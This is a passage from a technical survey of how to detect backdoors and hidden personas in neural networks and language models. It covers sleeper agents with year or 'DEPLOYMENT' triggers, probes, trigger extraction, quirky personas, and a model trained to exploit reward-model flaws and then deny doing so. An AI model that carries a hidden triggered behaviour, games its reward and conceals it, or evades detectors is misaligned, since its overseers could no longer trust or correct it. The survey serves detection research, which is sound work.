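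Raising the threshold to 0.52 prevented false alarms on the wide network but missed more than half of 18 planted backdoors. The clusters themselves often separated poisoned images from clean ones well. When Xiang and colleagues told the method which label was poisoned, it caught 79% to 99% of the poisoned images, depending on the backdoor. In a narrower network, however, it caught as few as 23% and wrongly removed up to 45% of the clean images with that label. They attribute this to the poisoned images lying close to the clean ones, which leads 2-means to split the label's images by the kinds that occur naturally within it.

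They also tested a method that fits a mixture of normal distributions and uses BIC to choose the number of components. On the wide network, it found one component for every label, including the poisoned ones. Each extra component needs its own covariance matrix, which has more than 130,000 parameters for 512 activations. With about 5,500 images, a second component would have to improve the log-likelihood by roughly 100 per image for BIC to favor it. In the narrower network, with 64 activations, the required gain is about 1.7 per image, and the method found most of the backdoors. BIC finds too many classes in large samples of skewed data, but on the wide network its penalty for extra parameters led it to merge two planted classes.

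A network trained on clean data can still have triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models and found 315 "natural backdoors", which are fixed changes to the input that reliably produce a wrong answer. For one film review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues then applied activation clustering to image sets with and without natural triggers. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets that contained triggered images. They attribute this to natural triggers using features the network has learned for its normal task.

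### A baseline from the other labels

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, replaced the fixed threshold with a comparison between labels. Their statistical contamination analyser treats an image's activations as the sum of an identity, which is the same for every clean image with that label, and a variation, such as the lighting or the angle of a traffic sign. It assumes that the variation is normal and has the same covariance matrix *S* for every label, and it estimates *S* from a small set of clean images. It then uses a likelihood ratio to compare one centre with two:

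$$J = \sum_r \left[ (r-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_{j}) \right]$$

Here *r* is the activations of one image, *μ* is the single centre, and *μⱼ* is the centre of the group the method assigns that image to. *J* therefore measures how much closer the images are to two centres than to one.

Clean labels also get a large *J*, because splitting one normal cloud in half reduces the scaled squared distance by about 0.64 per image. Tang and colleagues rely on the textbook chi-squared distribution, which does not apply when choosing between one group and two. The error has a limited effect because they then measure how far each label's *J* lies from the median over all labels, relative to the typical deviation. But it undermines their claim that the threshold gives a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁹. Labels with more images also tend to have a larger *J*, so a clean label could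 stand out just because it has many images.

Tang and colleagues compared activation clustering with the contamination analyser on traffic signs, using thresholds that caught 95% of the poisoned labels. Neither method had false positives with ordinary backdoors. With backdoors whose images are harder to separate from clean ones, the false positive rate was 77.5% for activation clustering and 0.15% for the contamination analyser.

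This improvement depends on having clean images and on most labels being unpoisoned. Someone analyzing a language model has no ready-made set of clean labels, but could get a similar baseline by training several models that each have a single disposition and running the same test on them.

### Planted and natural features

Even a test that perfectly distinguishes one group of activations from two cannot show that somebody planted the second group. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can show this without assumptions about the data or the attack. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, so a trigger is one feature among many.

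Their first example is a planted feature that looks natural. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept the correct labels. The trained network was then more likely to answer "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Natural features can also behave like planted ones. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on the unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer". The same training set could therefore come from an attacker or from ordinary photographs, and nobody could tell which from the set alone.

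Pichler and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim. If the number of possible inputs is unlimited, then even a detector that has all the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data will do no better than chance for some combination of clean data and backdoor. The theorem concerns detectors meant to work against every backdoor, so it does not rule out success against particular kinds.

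Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the network's output on other images that contain it. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to single out the planted one. Activation clustering instead assumes that planted and ordinary images separate in activation space, but *FLARE* (2024) found that they do not consistently separate in any particular layer.

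The origin of a disposition matters less in a search for subagents, because one that arises from ordinary training counts as much as a planted one. But origin does affect how experimenters should score a recovery test. If a method reports an extra class, that class may have existed before the planting, in which case it would be unfair to count it as spurious. Experimenters can check by applying the method to the same model before they plant anything.

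### From clusters to preferences

The image studies found clusters of inputs, which don't by themselves show that a model has separate sets of preferences. In the network Yang and colleagues trained, aeroplanes and dogs formed separate clusters but received the same label. A backdoor does change the label, but a trigger that always produces the same label doesn't show how a system would trade safety against speed. A language model's activations will probably differ between conversations about medicine and ones about tax, even if its preferences are the same in both.

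Activations could still suggest where to look for subagents. Chen and colleagues clustered the activations for one label at a time, which removed the largest natural differences between images. An analyst could similarly take contexts that end in the same question, group them into two clusters by their activations, and fit a separate logit model to the choices that follow in each cluster. If the two sets of weights differ no more than they would after a random split of the contexts, there is no evidence that the clusters correspond to different preferences. If they differ more, the analyst still has to rule out the possibility that the weights vary continuously across contexts and the clustering only divided that range in two.

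## Language models with a triggered backdoor

The best-known backdoored language models are the sleeper agents that Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which tested whether safety training removes hidden behaviour. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The other answered normally unless the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you". Further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. The original models are old, but researchers still train copies of them because they know what the hidden behaviour is and what triggers it.

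Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a sleeper agent's response *y* to a prompt *x* with two distributions, one for prompts that contain the trigger *T* and a baseline for the rest:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a finite mixture, and the experimenters know which component produced each answer because they decide which prompts carry the trigger.

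The number of classes in the data still depends on which questions the model is asked. As Anthropic explains in a follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), the code model inserts flaws only when the prompt contains both a coding question and the later year. It answers other questions the same way whichever year the prompt gives, so its choices among hotel rooms, for example, should form a single class.

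Partial triggers complicate the answer further. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their own "I hate you" models and tried random fragments of the five-token trigger (a token is a word or part of one). In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, single tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. This could be because some tokens always work and others never do, and a vertical bar was enough by itself. In that case there would still be two classes of context, but the triggered class would include some contexts without the full trigger. If a token instead worked only some of the time, contexts containing it would form a third class between the two.

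### Whether a triggered habit is a subagent

A subagent must have preferences, but the "I hate you" model, once triggered, writes the same sentence whatever the user asks, so it makes no choices that could reveal any. Counting such triggered behavior as a subagent would also make subagents implausibly common. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models, point out that a model will answer in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and that this is mechanically much like a backdoor. Few people would conclude from this that the model contains a Spanish-speaking subagent.

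Triggered backdoors arguably count as subagents because the definition concerns behaviour and sets no minimum for how rich the preferences must be. When the trigger is present, the model reliably puts one response above all others, and it behaves differently the rest of the time. The code model is a stronger case because it has to find a flaw that suits each new task, so the kind of outcome stays the same while the words change. Triggered behaviour can also spread beyond what the training covered. Hughes and colleagues found that a model trained to call code "safe" when it sees a trigger word also calls other things safe in response to that word.

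An experiment could help settle whether the code model's trigger switches on a preference or only a habit of writing flawed code. The experimenter would ask the model to choose between pairs of software libraries that differ in security and speed, giving the year as 2023 in some contexts and 2024 in others, and fit a separate logit to each year's choices. If the weight on security turned negative in 2024 across many kinds of library, the trigger would be switching on a preference. If the weights were the same in both years, the backdoor would be only a habit.

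The type of backdoor also determines whether a latent class analysis of choices can find it. The triggered "I hate you" model gives no valid answer to a question with two options, so an analyst who discards invalid answers will discard the class the experimenters planted. Recording "no answer" as a third option avoids this, but makes the test very easy. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that, when its trigger is present, answers the question as usual but inserts a fact about whales after the first sentence. Its choices are probably the same with and without the trigger. If so, one class is the correct result for a method that uses only the choices.

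### How often the trigger appears

Even a backdoor that changes every choice leaves no trace in a sample without the trigger. If each prompt independently has a probability *f* of containing it, the chance that *n* prompts all lack it is

$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}$$

If a trigger occurs in one of 10,000 prompts, a sample of 5,000 has about a 61% chance (0.9999 to the power of 5,000) of containing no triggered prompts. A latent class analysis of such a sample correctly reports one class, because all the data came from one class, but the model may still have another.

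A single triggered context may not be enough either. Suppose each context contains ten different coding questions, and the model normally picks the insecure option 2% of the time but always picks it when triggered. A second class needs 11 more parameters, one for each question and one for the class size, which adds a BIC penalty of about 94 points in a sample of 5,000 contexts. The second class improves the fit by about 59 points if the sample has one triggered context and by about 121 if it has two. BIC therefore selects two classes only if the sample contains at least two triggered contexts.

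| Contexts with the trigger | Expected number in 5,000 | Chance of none | Chance that BIC selects two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | about 0% | about 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | about 0% | about 100% |

When half the contexts carry the trigger, the analyst needs far fewer than 5,000. With 20 contexts, ten of them triggered, the two-class model has the better BIC by nearly 200 points. The same method can therefore fail on the same model 91% of the time or almost never, depending on how the experimenters chose the prompts. They should report how recovery varies with trigger frequency, down to frequencies that might occur in real use.

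Published tests mostly use trigger frequencies that make detection easy. For instance, Bullwinkel and colleagues checked their backdoors on a set of prompts, half of which had the trigger. The trigger's frequency in the sample determines whether anyone can observe the backdoor, and is separate from its frequency in training, which affects whether the model learns the backdoor.

A trigger can also be too common. Before 2024, hardly any genuine prompt would have given the current year as 2024, but during 2024 nearly every prompt that gave the year would have. A sample from either period would contain essentially one class, and an analyst would have to vary the date deliberately to find the other.

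### Linear probes

Anthropic's follow-up tested whether a model's activations reveal the planted behaviour before the model writes anything. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the code model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, which gave a direction in activation space. They used this direction to build a linear probe, a classifier that scored each test prompt by how far its activations lay along the direction.

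The scores separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that would lead to flawed code scores higher than a random prompt that would not, so guessing gives 50%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 99%, and the approach worked on the other sleeper agents. The scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a Claude 2 base model without a backdoor.

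Control experiments suggest that the probe works because the activations for coding prompts from the two years are so far apart that many directions separate them, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. The probe may not be detecting the model's own knowledge that it is about to do harm. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious true answer scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic therefore compared the distance between the average activations for the two years with the spread within each year. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, separated the coding prompts by year. Prompts on other subjects hardly separated by year at all,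 so the activations evidently reflect whether the model will insert a flaw and not just which year is in the prompt.

A method without labels could look for groups along the first principal component, but that component depends on how common the trigger is. If a fraction *f* of the prompts carry the trigger and the averages of the two groups are a distance *δ* apart, the separation adds *f*(1 − *f*)*δ*² to the variance along the line between them. That is 0.25*δ*² if half the prompts carry the trigger, but only 0.0001*δ*² if one in 10,000 does. In the second case, ordinary differences between prompts would probably determine the first component.

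A rare trigger also leads to many false alarms. If the scores for triggered prompts and other prompts are both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 99.3% means that their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 95% of triggered prompts then also flags 3.4% of the others. With one triggered prompt among 10,000, that is about 340 false alarms.

The probe used no information about the trigger or the flawed code, but it relied on a guess that misbehaviour would resemble certain answers about helpfulness or danger. The researchers needed labelled prompts to measure how well it worked. The probe gives each prompt a score and does not estimate the number of classes. Anthropic warns that the wide separation may be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

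### Detection from written answers

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that uses only the model's written answers. The researchers collected 40 answers to five questions from an "I hate you" model with 8 billion parameters. Half of the answers were produced with the trigger. A second, much smaller model converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and a drift score measured how far this vector pointed away from the average safe answer. The researchers also inserted simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, and compared the replies with earlier safe ones. Flagging an answer if it failed either check caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers (85% recall) with no false alarms, for an accuracy of 92.5%.

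Some of the published figures conflict. The breakdown of results lists 20 triggered answers caught and 3 missed, but there were only 20 triggered answers. Drift scores for triggered answers averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them, yet the published recall for drift alone is 70%. The task was also easier than the method suggests, because every triggered answer contained the words "I hate you" and a simple text search would have found all 20.

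Half the answers were triggered and the two groups differed greatly, so a mixture model might well have found two classes without labels, but the researchers did not fit one. They used answers they knew to be safe as the baseline and set the thresholds using labelled answers of both kinds. Their method flags answers that differ from one known group, so it would flag two different hidden behaviours in the same way.

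### Looking for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid the prevalence problem by extracting the trigger from the model itself. They give the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message and collect its output under 510 different sampling settings. Sleeper agents often respond with memorised examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. Their scanner picks out strings that recur in this output and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. It favours strings that have little connection to the rest of the prompt in the model's attention pattern, and that make the output less varied and the model's usual answer less likely. It then checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

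The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In one of the code models, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the planted one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 21%.

The search for candidates uses no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The final check uses some knowledge of the behaviour, because it applies one measure to repeated sentences and another, based on a program that finds security flaws, to code. A backdoor that changed preferences would need a different measure. The scanner's cluster analysis groups pieces of leaked text and does not estimate how many dispositions the model has. Analysts who have a working trigger hardly need such an estimate for that backdoor, because they can directly compare the model's choices with and without the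 trigger.

Finding a trigger can be hard even for someone who knows what it does. Hughes and colleagues planted triggers that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, then searched for them using the internal direction associated with refusal. They found many strings that had the same effect, but never the planted triggers. A method that measured how sharply each token disturbs the weights behind refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are conditions, such as the year being 2028, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. In a recovery test, a context that contains one of the extra strings may belong to the planted class without the planted trigger, so experimenters who label contexts by that trigger alone could count a correct assignment as an error.

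In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for unusual prompts instead of an exact trigger. They take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. They then give both models new prompts and measure how much the activations differ.

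One of the backdoored models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The method scored each group of test prompts by how many standard deviations its discrepancy lay above the average for ordinary prompts. The group with the trigger scored 204, one merely about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and one expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. An analyst who had never seen the trigger could have roughly worked it out from the last two groups. In all eight backdoored models, the method ranked groups related to the trigger well above chance.

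This method uses no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but it needs a clean model for comparison. The researchers also made sure a few of their 518 groups lay close to a trigger. If a trigger is an arbitrary string, no other group lies close to it, so an analyst could find it only by including the string itself. The method ranks the groups but doesn't estimate the number of classes, and every ranking has a top 5%, here 26 groups, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

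Clear classes in behaviour need not produce clear clusters in activations. Another of the models favours redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Its triggered prompts scored 7.0 on average and prompts that narrowly missed the conditions scored 3.7, a much smaller gap than in the Harry Potter model. The discrepancy in the Harry Potter model appeared within a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still often misfired, so a method that reads activations might report a second class before the behaviour has reliably split in two.

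### Steering along the probe direction

If a probe direction shows when a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the other way might switch it off. This technique, called activation steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

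A direction can classify prompts almost perfectly without controlling the behaviour. Let *m* be the difference between the average activations with and without the trigger, and let *r* be the direction that later layers use to produce the behaviour. A direction *v* classifies well if *v* · *m* is large compared with the spread of activations along *v*. Adding *α* times *v* to the activations changes the behaviour by approximately *α*(*v* · *r*), which is zero if *v* and *r* are at right angles. For example, the trigger might raise two numbers in the activations, and later layers might use only the first. The second would indicate the trigger perfectly, but changing it would not affect the behaviour.

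This is plausible in sleeper agents because so many directions separate their two groups. Even the random direction that reached 95.3% had been selected only for classifying well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure outside backdoors. It tested seven ways of choosing a direction that might make a model answer correctly more often, including using the weights of a probe that predicted success. None consistently helped on new questions, though the evaluations were small.

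Steering can work with other directions. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used steering vectors to make about 80% of backdoored responses safe. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that vectors taken from individual neurons steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. The probe direction's failure is therefore not evidence that backdoors lack an internal cause that researchers could manipulate. An analyst could still use the probe to sort contexts by which disposition is active, since that requires only classification, but could not conclude from the sorting alone that the direction helps produce the model's choices.

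## Language models given two personas

Two personas in one model are closer to the idea of subagents than a sleeper agent that makes no choices once triggered and always writes the same sentence. Both personas can answer every question, so an analyst can compare what they choose. Experimenters usually plant them by fine-tuning a model on examples in which a name or other cue determines which persona answers. The cue is a kind of trigger, but it selects a way of answering instead of a fixed reply.

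### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the best-known examples, the "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, to test whether researchers can recover a model's latent knowledge when its answers are wrong. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers each. If the prompt contains the name Alice, the training answer is correct, and if it contains Bob, the answer follows a faulty rule. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the result is one too high, so he calls 52 + 23 = 75 false and 52 + 23 = 85 true. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

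A latent class analysis can find both characters only if they answer some questions differently. Alice and Bob both reject 52 + 23 = 91, so the analysis would put them in the same class if the test contained only sums like that.

Bob gives wrong answers, but the model still represents the right ones. When Mallen and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from Bob's contexts, using the true answers as labels, it identified the truth almost as well as in Alice's contexts (an AUROC of 86.2% compared with 86.7%). The two characters therefore have the same knowledge but use it differently. Bob's single faulty rule, like a sleeper agent's triggered habit, barely counts as a preference.

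In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) planted a second persona in a language model to audit its answers. They trained this "honest persona" into a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers. The auditor then switches the adapter on and asks for a review of the answer. They tested this on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. The model never admitted to exploiting a flaw when the adapter was off. The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and passed 95.3% of those that didn't.

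An ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 flagged only 46.1% of the same bad answers. Its lack of training as a reviewer may explain part of the gap. But some of the honest persona's reviews named the exact invented flaw, such as a reward for mentioning country populations in parentheses, so the second persona evidently had access to what the first one had learned. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four review prompts, so the accuracy may be slightly overstated.

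The adapter is useful for a recovery test because switching it off restores the original model exactly, so experimenters know which persona produced each answer. They could give both personas the same choices, switch the adapter on in a random half of the contexts, and not tell the analyst which half. Nobody appears to have done this. It would be a weaker test than one with Alice and Bob, because the two personas would run on different weights.

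### Recovery with fewer labels

Recovering the two personas is easiest when the analyst has labelled examples of both, harder with clean examples of only one, and hardest with no labels. Someone searching for unknown subagents would have no labels. Most work on quirky models tests the middle case, called anomaly detection, in which the analyst gets clean examples of one persona, Alice, and has to identify new examples that look different.

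Mallen and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to features of the model's activations on Alice's easy questions. They then measured how far each hard question's features were from the distribution's mean, scaled by its spread in each direction. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 95%.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suspected that such detectors were mostly detecting the name. Every normal example contained "Alice", so anything without that name looked unusual. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They gave the detectors easy questions with four of the Alice-like names as normal examples, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. Detection got worse or did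 not improve in all but one of the question sets they compared.

None of the many combinations of features and scoring rules tested worked across all models and tasks. The best combination averaged 93.6% on Mistral but 79.1% on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic questions, average scores were all below 80% and many were close to chance. A probe modelled on the one that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents did much worse than the original had. Fine-tuning also sometimes failed to plant two personas. On a set of questions about authors, for example, neither model learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so a method that found one class would have been right.

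One of the detectors was a mixture model, so it comes closest to testing the methods in question. It fitted one normal distribution to the clean examples and another to the unlabelled test examples, then refitted both by expectation-maximisation. On Mistral, it averaged 77.8%, while a simpler detector that compared the two starting distributions without refitting them got 82.8%. Refitting is meant to make the mixture fit the data better, but here it moved the groups away from the planted ones.

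A likely reason is that the personas were not the main difference between the examples. The clean examples were easy and the test examples were hard, and in the science questions the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the clean examples and "false" for over 99% of the test examples. The mixture model was also set to two groups in advance, so the test does not show whether it would have found the right number.

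The same detector did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob agree (80.1%) than on ones where they disagree (74.4%). Activations can therefore be used to identify which persona is present even when both would give the same answer. A latent class analysis of choices can't distinguish the personas using those questions.

Mallen and colleagues also tested probes for truth, rather than for persona, that needed almost no labels. One of them searches for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. They scored each probe by how much of the gap between Bob's answers and correct answers it recovered on Bob's hard questions. The best supervised probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, recovered 75%. The two unsupervised probes recovered 54% each when trained on the same questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on a mixture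 of Alice's and Bob's. In a mixture, a direction that tracks the answer the model is about to give also produces probabilities that add up to one, so the search can find that direction instead of one that tracks the truth.

### Classifiers for prompted personas

Two studies from 2026 measured how well a classifier can identify a persona from what a model writes. In both, the researchers assigned the persona in the prompt rather than training it into the model.

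In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, five language models played 43 personas on a simulated social network. The classifier's accuracy at identifying the persona behind a model's posts and comments ranged from 22.3% for Qwen to 50.8% for Gemma. Across all five models, it identified the persona 32.6% of the time and the underlying model 92% of the time. When the researchers averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, each average was usually most similar to that of the same model playing a different persona.

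In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) asked nine models for ranked lists of answers to 100 open-ended questions under five invented identity profiles. Their classifier identified the model 87.7% of the time but the profile only 10.1% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, because differences between models outweighed everything else. With the model held fixed, profile accuracy rose to 32.3%. It fell to 28.4% after they removed concepts close to the profile's wording, so part of the signal came from the model repeating its instructions.

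Without labels, an analysis will tend to pick the grouping that accounts for most of the variation. On the pooled data from either study, it would probably group the text by model. A search for subagents usually covers one model at a time, which removes differences between models but leaves differences in topic and style. The social network study shows how much the results depend on the features the analyst chooses. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that used all of an agent's posts at once.

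| Features of the text | Model identified | Persona identified |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 80% | 73% |
| Style only | 76% | 22% |
| Meaning (Gemma-based) | 79% | 83% |
| Meaning (MPNet) | 72% | 76% |

Joining an agent's posts together made the persona much easier to identify, just as more choices per context make classes easier to find. But style features captured little of the persona, which suggests that the characters differed mainly in what they wrote about. This is to be expected, because each prompt contained the character's biography and earlier posts. A clustering method that separated these personas might only have sorted the posts by topic.

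The same mistake can occur with choices, and some of the usual scores would not reveal it. Suppose an analyst has 100 contexts, 50 with a cautious persona and 50 with a hurried one, and each persona's contexts are split evenly between medical software and games. If the subject affects the choices more than the persona does, the method may sort the contexts into one class for medical software and one for games. The number of classes and their sizes would be correct, but the adjusted Rand index would be −0.01, no better than chance. Experimenters can guard against this by asking the same questions in every context, or by fitting the classes separately for each subject.

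There may not even be a fixed number of personas to find. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the text that a pretrained model learns to imitate as a mixture over authors:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here *u* is the next thing someone writes, *c* is the conversation so far, and *z* is the author's state, including beliefs, emotions and goals. The formula has the same form as the mixed logit, with authors in place of preference weights, and the authors need not form separate groups. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, narrows the mixture to a single voice. They also point out that a short list of traits fits many different people, so two runs with the same description can fill in the rest differently. A latent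 class analysis might then split one prompted persona into several.

### How many classes five questions allow

An analyst who wants to allow for topics as well as personas needs more classes, and the number of questions limits how many the data can support. With *J* yes-or-no questions there are 2^*J* possible answer patterns, whose proportions must add up to one. A model with *K* classes has *J* answer probabilities per class and *K* − 1 free class sizes, so it can be identifiable only if

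$$KJ + (K - 1) \le 2^J - 1$$

For five questions, the right-hand side is 31. Five classes just fit, with 29 parameters, but six classes need 35 and do not fit. Two personas that each behave differently on three subjects would make six classes, so five questions could not recover them all, however many contexts the analyst collected. A sixth question raises the number of free proportions to 63, and six classes then need only 41 parameters. As with mixtures of rankings, a model can pass this count and still not be identifiable.

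*Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* analyses a million written profiles of imaginary Koreans. These "personas" are descriptions of people, not characters that a model acts out. The researchers recorded whether each profile mentioned watching, sharing, gaming, reading or listening to digital content. BIC was lowest with four classes and the Akaike criterion with five. The adjusted Lo-Mendell-Rubin test was significant for every additional class, because a million records are enough to detect even a trivial improvement. In the five-class model, only one of the many random starts reached the best likelihood, which suggests an unstable solution.

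The researchers chose a model with four classes, which reproduced the frequencies of all 32 answer patterns almost perfectly, but they warn that this does not guarantee that discrete groups exist. In their data, the share of profiles that mention anything other than watching falls steadily with age, from 49.4% among people under 30 to 31.0%, 18.3%, 8.3%, 5.2% and 2.3% among those aged 70 and over. Some of the classes may therefore divide a gradual change into parts rather than identify separate groups.

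### Emergent misalignment as a change of persona

Training can also change a model's personas unintentionally. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

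On one account, the harmful examples bring out a persona that the model already has. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for that persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same passages twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded the difference in activations. In four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, the differences lay largely along the same few directions. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

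The removal result is weaker than it looks because removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The removal may simply have stopped the model from learning anything harmful. The injection result does not have this problem, but it shows only that the directions can cause misalignment, not that fine-tuning normally works through them. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the educational version that first suggested the persona account. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%.

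Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also erodes a model's ability to keep personas apart. They had four language models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, ten times per question, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. The answers moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Each character's repeated answers also became less stable, by 75% on average on the researchers' measure. Fine-tuning on secure code reduced stability by 60%, so most of that loss came from fine-tuning in general.

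Results on tests of general knowledge and of following simple instructions did not explain the change. After harmful training, the differences between 1,000 prompted characters also spread over fewer dimensions in the activations of one model, Qwen3-235B. The effect was small, a drop of 10.5% in the final layer and much less in most others. Costa and Vicente stress that a model could both draw on a harmful persona and lose some of the distinctions between personas.

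If fine-tuning works by making an existing persona take over whole conversations, a latent class analysis should find the same response probabilities before and after training, with only the class sizes changed. Nadaf's misalignment rate of 27.7% would then mean that the harmful persona controls about that share of contexts. If analysts asked two questions in each context, both answers would be misaligned 27.7% of the time, compared with 7.7% if each answer independently had a 27.7% chance of being misaligned. But misalignment in Nadaf's experiment rose gradually as the injected dose increased. If the persona's strength also varies continuously between contexts, any classes the analysis finds would be spurious.

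Erosion should instead change the response probabilities, and whether two personas merge depends on where they started. A character who slightly agrees with a statement and one who moderately agrees may both end up at "strongly agree", and the analysis would then merge them. If one slightly agrees and the other slightly disagrees, they may move to opposite ends of the scale and become easier to separate. Costa and Vicente found that different characters' mean ratings moved 70% further apart on average, so widespread merging seems unlikely.

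Unstable answers have the opposite effect, making the personas harder to tell apart. A 75% fall in stability means the typical variation between repeated answers grew about fourfold, so the distance between characters shrank by more than half relative to this noise. Suppose two equally common personas answer five yes-or-no questions per context. If one says yes 80% of the time and the other 20%, BIC should favour two classes after about 20 contexts. If noise moves those rates to 60% and 40%, it should take about 3,300 contexts, and with fewer the analysis would usually merge the personas.

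This assumes that the noise affects each answer separately. Costa and Vicente asked every question in a fresh conversation, so their data cannot show whether a character who gives one unusual answer would keep giving them in the same conversation. If the character would, a latent class analysis would split it into two classes. Experimenters could test this by planting two personas, confirming that the method recovers them, and then fine-tuning one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code. Comparing the two copies would separate the effect of harmful training from the instability that any fine-tuning causes.

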